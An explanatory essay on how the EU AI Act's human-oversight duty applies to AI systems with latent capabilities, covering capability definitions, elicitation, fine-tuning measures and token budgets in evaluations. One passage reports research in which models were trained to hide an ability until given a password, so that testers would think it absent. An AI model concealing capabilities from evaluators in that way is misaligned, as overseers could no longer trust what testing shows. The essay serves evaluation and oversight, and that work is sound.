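# Knowing what an AI system can and cannot do: Article 14(4)(a) of the EU AI Act and latent or emergent capabilities

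## What does the EU AI Act expect a human overseer to know?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions start to apply in stages. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few practices, imposes few requirements on most systems, and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk systems, including software that sorts CVs for recruiters, systems that score exams, credit scoring that can lead to someone being denied a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

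Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under paragraph 4(a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do. The rest of paragraph 4 requires that they be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a machine produces. These abilities depend on the understanding required by point (a). For example, a person who does not know where a system goes wrong has little basis for overriding it. For systems built on general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, it is an open question how much anyone can know in advance about what the system can and cannot do.

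### The roles, with one example

Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applications, and a supermarket chain buys it to hire store staff. The firm is the *provider* because it developed the system, or had someone develop it, and sells it under its own name. The chain is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority in a professional setting. The overseer is a recruiter at the chain who checks the rankings before anyone rejects an applicant.

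The firm licenses the language model inside its tool from another company. An *AI model* is the trained component, which here takes in text and produces text. The *AI system* is the whole product: the model, the firm's instructions to it, the link to the applicant database, and the screen that shows the recruiter a score. Article 14 applies to the system. The Act's definition, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72* page, covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as recommendations, operate with varying levels of autonomy, and may adapt after deployment. If the firm later lets the tool check references, write to applicants and book interviews with little human involvement between steps, the tool becomes an *agent*, a word the Act does not define.

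The *intended purpose* is the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions, in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. For the hiring tool, it might be ranking applications for store jobs in two languages. The provider's choice determines what counts as the system's performance, because Article 3(18) defines "performance" as the ability of a system to achieve its intended purpose. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), repeats this definition. The hiring tool's performance would therefore be how well it ranks those applications. The tool may also be able to write a convincing fake reference, but the legal definition of performance doesn't cover that ability.

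### What the provider has to write down

The provider tests the system and writes the results into the instructions for use. The deployer chooses someone to oversee the system and gives that person the instructions. Article 13(3)(b) lists seven items the instructions must contain on the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance". The middle column below paraphrases the European Commission's *Article 13* page, and the right-hand column applies each item to the invented hiring tool.

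| Item | What the instructions must contain | For the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | The intended purpose | Ranking applications for store jobs |
| (ii) | The accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and that the deployer can expect, with metrics for accuracy, plus known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | How often the tool agrees with experienced recruiters; a warning that scanned CVs lower the figure |
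| (iii) | Known or foreseeable circumstances, in intended use or foreseeable misuse, that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Low scores for career breaks, which may disadvantage parents |
| (iv) | Where applicable, the system's technical means of helping to explain its output | A view of the passages that affected the score |
| (v) | When appropriate, performance for particular persons or groups | Accuracy for applicants over fifty |
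| (vi) | When appropriate, specifications for the input data, or other relevant information on the training, validation and testing data | CVs as text files, in German or French |
| (vii) | Where applicable, information that helps deployers interpret and use the output | A note that a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of success in the job |

Item (ii) is the most important. It turns a test result into a statement about what the deployer can expect, which relies on the test conditions resembling the conditions of use. Item (iii) also covers misuse, but only in circumstances that are known or foreseeable.

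No item requires the provider to list everything the system can do. The opening phrase might, if "capabilities" is read without qualification, but the words "of performance" may limit the capabilities as well as the limitations. In that case, the provider has to describe what the system can do towards its intended purpose, and has to include an ability outside that purpose only if it foresees the ability as a source of risk. This is probably the more natural reading, since the list starts with the intended purpose, but the wording is ambiguous.

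Article 13(2) also requires the information to be concise, complete, correct and clear. A provider can meet all four requirements for a system with one narrow job, but the more a system can do, the harder it is to be both concise and complete. Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests including examples of limitations and of intended and precluded uses. The legislators knew that a deployer's actions may influence how a system behaves, because the recital includes such actions among the circumstances to describe. Under Article 13(3)(c), the instructions must also list changes that the provider fixed in advance at the initial conformity assessment, the check that precedes sale. An unplanned change may count as a "substantial modification", which has separate legal consequences.

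Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. This duty is firmer than the general AI literacy duty in Article 4, which legislators softened in 2026. Providers and deployers must now support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. However, an overseer's competence cannot make up for gaps in what the provider found out about the system and chose to document.

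### "Properly understand the relevant capacities"

Under Article 14(4), the provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to do the things it lists. Point (a), as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, begins "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations of the high-risk AI system". Article 13 uses "capabilities" where Article 14 uses "capacities". The Act defines neither word on its own, and nothing in the two articles suggests a difference in meaning.

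"Enabled" means that the provider has to make it possible for the recruiter to understand the tool. The supermarket chain has to pick a recruiter who is able to understand it. Neither duty explicitly requires anyone to check whether she does. "As appropriate and proportionate" means that the duty depends on the case, in line with Article 14(3), which requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. An overseer should therefore need to know more about a more autonomous system.

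The Act doesn't say how to measure whether an overseer "properly" understands a system. The sensible measure is whether she understands it well enough to prevent or reduce the risks, which is the aim in Article 14(2). An auditor would still need a way to establish this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from checklists to empirical tests of whether oversight works in a particular context. A typical checklist item would record that someone has made the overseer aware of her tendency to overtrust AI output. A recruiter could satisfy every item of that kind and still be unable to predict any of the tool's mistakes.

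The overseer needs to understand only the "relevant" capacities and limitations, which probably means those that bear on the risks described in Article 14(2), which arise in the intended use or in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider makes the first decision about what is relevant, before the sale, and can consider only the abilities it knows about.

Under the second half of point (a), overseers must also be able to monitor the system's operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". The legislators thus accepted that a description of the system can be incomplete, since a system whose instructions covered everything would have no unexpected performance to detect. They acknowledged this more openly in 2026, when they listed "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks inherent in AI that the high-risk requirements address.

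Monitoring does not fully make up for an incomplete description, because the recruiter can only notice something unexpected if she knows what to expect, and she learns that largely from the instructions. Suppose the hiring tool can infer from an applicant's phrasing that he has a chronic illness, and marks him down for it. If the firm never discovered this ability, the instructions will not cover it, and the recruiter will see a middling score like any other. Under the legal definition, an ability outside the intended purpose is not strictly "performance", so it would have to count as an anomaly, and overseers can only treat it as one if they recognise it.

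### What the 2021 proposal demanded

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal required more of overseers. The Berkman Klein Center's *Translational model for Human Oversight measures*, which applied the proposal to a tool for finding vocational students in Helsinki who need extra support, reproduces the clause. Overseers had to "fully understand the capacities and limitations" of the system, not just the "relevant" ones, and monitor it so that they could detect and address signs of anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance "as soon as possible". These two requirements were in some tension, since a person who fully understands a system should not often be surprised by it.

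The Berkman Klein Center's suggestions for meeting this standard seem designed for systems with a narrow purpose. Engineers would explain accurately what the system can and cannot do by describing the bounds of its data sets. Overseers would receive counterfactual explanations, which state what would have had to be different for the system to reach another result. Both ideas are reasonable for a tool that uses a defined set of school records to predict which students are struggling. They help much less with a general-purpose language model, because its training text is so broad that the bounds of the data reveal little about its abilities, and a counterfactual explanation covers only one output at a time.

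The final text replaced "fully" with "properly", added "relevant" and dropped "as soon as possible". These changes made the duty achievable by no longer requiring complete knowledge of the system's abilities. Read literally, the proposal would have kept off the market any system whose abilities its provider had not exhaustively identified, which would probably have excluded everything built on a large language model. An ability that surprised the overseer would have been evidence that the proposed standard had not been met, but it is compatible with full compliance under the final text if the provider made a defensible selection of what was relevant. Handling unknown abilities therefore depends somewhat less on the provider's description and somewhat more on the overseer's vigilance.

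### No practice yet

There are no enforcement decisions on what "properly" or "relevant" means, because nobody has had to apply this wording yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the legislators postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Articles 13, 14 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market when the rules begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by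 2 August 2030 in any case.

The legislators attributed the delay partly to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. A timetable from the Council of the EU shows that the deadline for the standards moved from April 2025 to August 2026. The standards matter because a provider who follows one cited in the Official Journal is presumed to conform to the legal requirements it covers.

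The draft standard that was to cover Article 14 has since been split into three. In February 2026, the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2026) still described prEN 18229-1 as a single text on logging, transparency and human oversight. The version that CEN submitted for public comment on 28 May covers only logging. *AI ACT and Standardization* (Portail Qualité, 2026), from Luxembourg's standards portal, lists transparency and human oversight as separate drafts, prEN 18229-2 and prEN 18229-3. The German standards body DIN (2026) published the human oversight draft on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October 2026. The draft's table of contents (DIN, 2026) has headings on testing for automation bias, on interpreting outputs, and on functions for overriding and reversing them. No heading mentions capacities and limitations,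 though the subject may come up under "training material for designated persons" or "instructions for use". The Commission must also issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, 25 and 26.

For now, interpretation has to rely on the wording, which assumes that the provider can establish before the sale what a system can do, that this stays the same during use, and that it fits in a document a recruiter can read. The assumption is sound for ordinary products. An engineer can calculate how much weight a lift will carry, the figure does not change when new tenants move in, and it fits on a small plate by the door. A program that looks for one type of fracture in X-ray images comes fairly close to meeting the assumption. The hiring tool is further from meeting it, because the tool contains a model with abilities that the software firm neither built nor asked for, the supermarket chain may connect the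 tool to other software, and the company that made the model may replace it with a newer one.

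## What is a capability that a system has but does not show?

A *capability*, or "capacity" in Article 14, is something a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not it usually does it. The conditions include the exact system, the task, the wording of the instructions, the tools the system can use, the amount of computation it may use and the number of attempts it gets. For example, a hiring tool has the capability to infer an applicant's chronic illness from his phrasing if it would do so under certain conditions, even if the software firm never tried those conditions.

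### Capability under stated conditions

The number of attempts is the easiest condition to quantify. If a model solves each problem of some kind in 2% of its attempts, a tester who allows one attempt per problem will report near-total failure. A tester who allows 100 independent attempts, and can recognise a correct answer, will see the model solve about 87% of the problems. Both results are correct. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability of success within a computing budget, with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, which is tiny, success is practically impossible. Above the higher one, the model succeeds too often for lucky guesses to explain it. The problems in this example would fall between the two.

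Small changes to a *prompt*, the text that a user or a program gives to a language model, can also alter the result. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) averages performance over a range of questions and prompts, and counts a capability as present only if the average stays well above a baseline, including after minor rewording. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) applies similar caution to failures: a model may fail a single test item because the question was ambiguous or the marking program misread the answer, so testers should look for a stable pattern over many similar items before they diagnose a weakness.

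Averages of this kind are useful for predicting ordinary use but are a poor guide to what a determined user could get out of a model, because one carefully chosen prompt may do far better than the average one.

A tool can give a system information that more computation cannot. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, describes a toy problem whose correct answer depends on whether two hidden digits differ. A system that sees only one digit is right half the time, however long it computes, but if it can see both, it can in principle be right every time. Similarly, the hiring tool cannot establish from a CV whether a forklift licence is still valid, but it could if the supermarket chain connected it to a licence register.

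A claim about a capability also has to specify which system it is about. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training has set. They count everything else as background conditions, including the rule for picking the next word, hidden instructions, content filters and any external program that acts on the output. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and suggest that a feature which stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. The EU AI Act draws a wider boundary, since Article 14 applies to the whole system that the provider sells. A model can therefore have an ability that the system built around it lacks.

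### Would it succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin's running example is a man called Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He will make mistakes if the light is poor or he is distracted, but he still has the skill. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what a person does on a given occasion. Similarly, language models perform better when a prompt includes a few solved examples or an instruction to reason in steps, although their parameters stay the same.

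The distinction can protect any claim of ability from contrary evidence, because someone who believes that a model can do something may blame every failure on bad conditions. In Kevin's case this excuse soon becomes implausible, since people know roughly what interferes with looking at a vase. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what interferes with a language model's performance, and the number of possible prompts is practically unlimited.

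A model can also succeed at a task without having the ability being tested. The simplest definition, which Harding and Sharadin suspect most practitioners hold, is that a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it does so reliably. They object that this counts coincidences as abilities. If someone tells a model to answer "57" to everything and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that it relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples where the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. A model may also answer correctly because it memorised the test questions and their answers during training.

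Harding and Sharadin's solution is a *conditional analysis*. Roughly, a model can do X if there are conditions in which it would reliably succeed at X when it tried. "Trying" here implies nothing about a will or an intention. A model tries to add, in their sense, when addition is the best explanation of its output. They propose a test in two parts:

- The output should change when someone alters the input in a way that matters to the task. If 23 becomes 24, a model that is adding will give a different answer.
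- The output should stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant, for instance when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

The model told to answer "57" fails the first part. An evaluator would run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that do not count as attempts, and check how often the remaining ones are correct. If the evaluator has to discard nearly everything, the result is weak evidence whatever the success rate.

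Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the second part of the test cannot be applied. A purely behavioural test also cannot separate two abilities that always lead to the same outputs, such as understanding a text and being very good at word statistics. This matters more to philosophers than to a recruiter, who gets the same rankings either way. More generally, several explanations may fit the same outputs, and Harding and Sharadin accept that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings to choose between them.

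A harder objection concerns a model that never tries. Suppose developers trained a model to refuse so thoroughly that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech, which is hypothetical for now. It might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried. The model would then have the ability under the conditional analysis, although most people would say that the training had removed it. Philosophers raised the same difficulty about human abilities in the 1960s. Harding and Sharadin can answer it by adding a requirement that the attempt be practically available to the model, meaning that the model has some real probability of making it. This seems right, but it brings the likelihood of an attempt back into a definition that was supposed to set it aside.

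### Capability and propensity

How often a system attempts something is part of its *propensity*, what it tends to do when left to its usual behaviour. If successes by accident are rare enough to ignore, the two are related as follows:

rate of the behaviour = probability of trying × probability of success when trying

Suppose the model inside the hiring tool tries to infer an applicant's health in one ranking out of 1,000, and is right nine times out of ten when it tries. It then makes a correct inference in 0.09% of rankings. If somebody asks it directly about an applicant's health, it may try almost every time, and its rate of correct inferences may rise to nearly 90%, even though it has learned nothing new.

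The formula also helps to distinguish the effects of different techniques. On Harding and Sharadin's account, solved examples in a prompt mainly make the model more likely to try the intended task, while a request to reason in steps makes it more likely to succeed. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers adjust a model according to people's preferences between its outputs, mostly makes it less likely to try something harmful. They give several reasons to think the underlying ability survives. This training changes the parameters little compared with earlier training, its usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model, and suitable prompts or a little further training can undo its effects.

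Under Article 14(4)(a), overseers should understand a system's capacities, but a recruiter mostly sees its propensities at work. After six months she may have an excellent sense of what the tool usually does with an application, but she will know much less about what it could do if the chain changed its instructions.

### Untried, suppressed or absent

A *latent capability* is an ability that a model's trained parameters already support but that the model has not shown under the conditions tried so far. When a system does not show an ability, either nobody has tried properly to bring it out, a safeguard suppresses it, or the system does not have it.

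Latent capabilities, which a system has but does not show, are common enough to worry evaluators. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) point out that people have drawn them out of models in numerous cases, sometimes long after release. To study the problem, the team trained models to hide an ability until the user enters a password. To a tester without the password, the ability would look absent.

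Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which the AI company Anthropic released in September 2026, are a clear example of suppression by safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one language model. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has more permissive safeguards for approved work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that only certain organisations in the United States can use Mythos, through Anthropic's trusted-access programmes. A tester with access only to Fable could evaluate the blocked tasks well and still learn little about the underlying model's ability to do them.

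Harding and Sharadin discuss an idealised version of this case, in which a content filter catches every harmful output. They conclude that the model keeps its general ability but lacks the ability *as deployed*. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. A person is still able to break vases, but not this one while it is wrapped. For an overseer, the ability as deployed is more useful to know about, as long as the filter stays in place. "The system cannot do this" and "the system does not do this while the filter works" describe the same behaviour today, but only the second helps her anticipate what might happen if someone reconfigures or bypasses the filter.

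*The Master Key Hypothesis* describes an ability as absent if the model would need explicit training to acquire it. A larger successor may still have an ability that the smaller model lacked.

These cases can be hard to tell apart from a system's outputs alone. A refusal suggests that a safeguard is active, but a poor answer could come from a model that lacks the ability or from a capable model given a badly worded prompt.

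### What a hundred failures are worth

A convincing demonstration shows that a system can do something, but failures usually do not show that it cannot. Under the conditional analysis, a model has a capability if there is at least one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, so a tester needs to find only one. Proving that there is none would mean going through every prompt, tool and budget, which is impossible. An inability can be proved in some cases where the system lacks information that the task requires, as with Liu's hidden digit, but the proof comes from the structure of the problem rather than from testing.

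The demonstration has to be convincing, so testers need enough successes to rule out luck and new questions to rule out memorisation. The number of successes needed depends on the ability. Harding and Sharadin note that for something like hate speech, people may be concerned if the model produces it in any situation at all.

Repeated failures can show how high the true success rate is likely to be at most. Suppose the software firm asks its tool 100 times to infer an illness from an application, and it never succeeds. If the true success rate were 3%, the probability of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 4.8%. The firm can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, this limit is three divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success. A limit of 3% is not very reassuring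 for a tool that handles 20,000 applications a year, because it allows for almost 600 successes.

This calculation assumes that the trials are independent, which is easy to get wrong. If the model always picks the most likely next word, sending the same prompt 100 times amounts to one trial. Testing 100 slight variations of one application is better, but they may all fail for the same reason.

More importantly, the limit holds only for the protocol that the firm tested. Another prompt might succeed 90% of the time, and the 100 failures would do almost nothing to rule that out. More trials of the same protocol would make the estimate more precise but would not extend it to other conditions. To learn about those, the firm has to work on *elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, supporting software, more computation or light further training. The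 *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance the firm measured and what better elicitation would obtain. The 100 failures with one prompt are far too little evidence to state in the instructions for use that the tool "cannot" infer health conditions.

### Eliciting and teaching

One way to elicit a latent ability is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further, usually on a comparatively small set of examples. If the model performs much better afterwards, however, the examples may have taught it a new ability rather than brought out one it already had. The difference matters in practice because anyone with a few examples and a little computing power may be able to bring out a latent ability, whereas teaching a new one takes more data and effort.

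Harding and Sharadin treat a fine-tuned model as, strictly speaking, a new model. Its success is therefore only indirect evidence of what the original can do, but the evidence is fairly good if the fine-tuning took very little computation. They suggest that the amount of computation needed could measure how hard an ability is to elicit.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, count information instead. Their measure starts from the model's *loss* on an example, which is low if the model gave the correct answer a high probability. A probability of 25% gives a loss of 2 bits, and a probability of 87% gives a loss of 0.2 bits. The unit comes from data compression, where the loss is the length of the message needed to convey the correct answer to someone who has an identical copy of the model.

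To calculate Excess Description Length (EDL), researchers record the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it. When training is over, they measure the average loss on new examples, the final test loss. They subtract this from each recorded loss and add up the results:

EDL = sum over all training examples of (loss before the update − final test loss)

The sum estimates how much the training data has added to the model's ability to predict new cases. In an invented example, two models answer questions with four options. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 2 bits, train on 1,000 examples, and end with a test loss of 0.2 bits.

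| | Loss at the start | Final test loss | Excess over the final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ability was latent | 2 bits | 0.2 bits | 1.8 bits on each of the first 5 examples, then none | 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits |
| The ability was new | 2 bits | 0.2 bits | Falls evenly from 1.8 bits to 0 over 1,000 examples | 1,000 × 0.9 = about 900 bits |

Comparing scores before and after training would show no difference between the two models. Their EDL differs by a factor of 100 because one model only had to learn which of its existing abilities the task required, while the other had to develop the ability.

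Donoway and colleagues prove that EDL cannot be negative on average as long as no training step is expected to make the model worse on new data, a condition that training for too long can violate. They also prove that the expected EDL is zero if the training labels are random, so a model gets no credit for memorising answers that are of no use elsewhere. As the amount of data grows, and if training approaches the best achievable loss, EDL per example converges to the per-example value of an older measure, surplus description length. Researchers can calculate EDL from training records and a test set, whereas the older measure requires them to know the best achievable loss, which they often don't.

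None of these theorems proves that latent abilities have a low EDL and new ones a high EDL. The paper relies on deliberately simple models of learning for that claim. In one, a learner chooses between eight equally likely rules, and a single example fits only one of them. The example removes all 3 bits of uncertainty, even if its label is just "yes" or "no". This may be how a few examples can elicit a latent ability. The paper's formal statement of this point is less secure, because its two assumptions can both hold only if the number of rules equals the number of possible answers, which excludes this case of eight rules and two answers.

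In another simple model, a task has many separate parts, and the learner has to encounter each one at least once. As the training set grows, the average EDL per example first rises, peaks at about 1.8 examples per part (about 180 examples for a task with 100 parts), and then falls. Donoway and colleagues expect this kind of initial rise when a model is acquiring something new, but expect the average to fall from the start when the model already has the ability.

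Their companion experiments support this, according to the summary in the paper. They tested models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and found both patterns. In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in a particular notation, so they knew the ability was present. A task that had previously looked like teaching then looked like elicitation, and the information it required fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

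*Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure and appears to be the companion paper, also covers reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. A few bits from a single example often unlocked a large part of a model's maximum performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result, measured in trained parameters. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A change this small can hardly contain a complex new skill, so the model probably had most of the skill already.

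EDL has limits that matter when it is used on a real product. The result depends on the training method, so figures are comparable only if the method stays the same. The theory covers learning from labelled examples but not yet reinforcement learning. A model's early progress in learning the required answer format is also easy to mistake for progress in the task itself, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer.

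Rare abilities are also hard to detect from an average. If a rule saves 1 bit but applies to only 1% of cases, learning it improves the average by just 0.01 bits per example. So an ability that affects only applicants with a particular illness could be latent, easy to elicit and serious for them, yet barely change the average.

The software firm licenses its model from another company, so it may not even have access to the parameters and training records that the calculation requires. It would also need a set of applications labelled with the applicants' illnesses, and it would have little reason to assemble one unless it already suspected what its tool could do.

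## How far do tests understate what a model can do?

The elicitation gap in a test may be negligible or may span most of the scoring scale. Testers cannot measure it directly because they can observe only the best performance anyone has obtained from the model so far, not the best possible. They estimate the gap by trying harder to elicit good performance and recording how much the score improves.

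The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has tried to make this work more systematic. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. Researchers who follow its checklist establish a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test material out of the data they use to improve performance, and fix obvious failures such as misusing a tool. They also report methods that did not help, so that others do not repeat them.

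### What each method adds

The easiest method is to change the prompt. A tester can add a few solved examples, ask the model to reason in steps, or ask for the answer in a different format. The format alone can have a large effect. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the questions and correct answers the same and changed only the form in which a model had to write its answer, for instance as plain text or as a labelled field for a computer program. Accuracy on a school science test moved by up to 70 percentage points, and the average shift over six tasks was 22.5 points.

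Making several attempts takes more computation and helps only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy for computer code, because a tester can run it. For other tasks, a model trained to rate answers, called a *verifier*, can choose among them.

Tools compensate for particular weaknesses. A calculator prevents arithmetic mistakes, and a search engine supplies facts the model never learned. A model with a larger *inference budget*, the amount of computation it may use on one task, can work longer, check its results and start again after a mistake. Fine-tuning usually takes the most effort, because the tester needs good example answers and the means to change the model's parameters.

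Gains on different tests are hard to compare, because ten points on a mathematics test may represent more progress than ten points on a vocabulary test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, therefore converted them into a common unit. They took a model that its developers had trained with an amount of computation C, and looked up its score with a given improvement. They then estimated the computation C′ that the developers would have needed to reach the same score by training alone:

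compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For example, researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computation, so the tools improved Toolformer's results on these tests by more than a roughly 20-fold increase in training computation would have.

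| Method | Example | Gain, as a multiple of training computation | One-time cost, as a share of the original training | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A few solved examples | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Prompting | Reasoning in steps | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Several attempts | A verifier picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
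| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | Training on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | About 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning | Training to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques in the survey improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some more than a twentyfold increase would. AISI puts such gains at five to twenty times, but the survey does not set twenty as an upper limit.

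These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they say they do not have high confidence in each estimate. Many of the figures are lower bounds, and most apply to one kind of task. Instruction training shows how uneven the gains can be, so nobody should multiply the figures together or read them as increases in general ability.

The newer evidence on this measure is thin. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that improvements after training add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. It also notes that nearly all the techniques in the earlier data date from 2022 and 2023, so there is little history to check such a rate against. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that such a multiplier can depend on the scale at which researchers calculate it. That paper is about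 training algorithms, but the problem probably applies here too, because reasoning in steps typically helps larger models more. A multiplier from a 2022 model is therefore weak evidence about a 2026 model.

### Larger inference budgets

Testers usually count an inference budget in *tokens*, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. If the budget is too small, the model may run out of tokens before it reaches an answer, and the tester will record a failure.

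Gan and colleagues report that the model Qwen3.5-4B scored 19.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when its answers were limited to 192 tokens. With a limit of 768 tokens, it scored 78% on the same problems. The shorter limit had cut off the model's reasoning.

The token limit also changed whether fine-tuning appeared to help. Fine-tuned models gave short answers and scored about the same under both limits. At 192 tokens, fine-tuning appeared to raise the score of a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, from 1% to 14%. At 768 tokens, the original model scored 24% and the fine-tuned one 14.5%, so fine-tuning had made it worse. The larger model still scored far below the smaller one, which suggests that even 768 tokens may have been too few for it.

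In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI reported a much larger study of the same effect, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They evaluated up to 12 language models on seven *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring method. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five of the benchmarks. For the other two, which cover cybersecurity, they reused AISI's earlier results for ten models on one and five on the other.

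On the five main benchmarks, the researchers tested each model with and without feedback. With feedback, the model was told whether its answer was correct or how many points it had earned; otherwise, it was told only that the answer had been saved. The cybersecurity tests always included feedback. Each model made five independent attempts at every task under each condition, with a budget of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to process, the model replaced the older parts with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, but the attempt ended early if the model kept submitting the same one.

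The table shows the average gain when the token budget rose from the upper end of usual practice to the study's maximum. The last column gives the rough gain per tenfold increase in tokens, because the budgets grew by very different factors.

| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget, in tokens | Study's budget | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert-level mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | About 12 |
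| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge in many subjects | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | About 6 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | About 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | About 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | About 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on both software benchmarks improve little when budgets go beyond the usual range. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only a little over a third and all six models were still improving at the maximum. The FrontierMath result is less certain than its size suggests, because the gain varied widely between models, the study used only 12 problems, and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

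The researchers treated a score as levelling off if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this standard, HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual budget for every model. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off that early. Without feedback, five of the six levelled off between the usual budget and the maximum, and the sixth was still improving. SWE-Bench Pro showed no consistent pattern.

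All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on 71 short hacking challenges. Three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The other two were the oldest model, which seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, and the newest, which was already completing most of the steps.

### Why fixed budgets understate newer models more

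On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with larger token budgets. A test that stops at 1 million tokens therefore captures most of what the older models can do but misses more of what the newer ones can. It may show some of the progress between generations, but not all of it.

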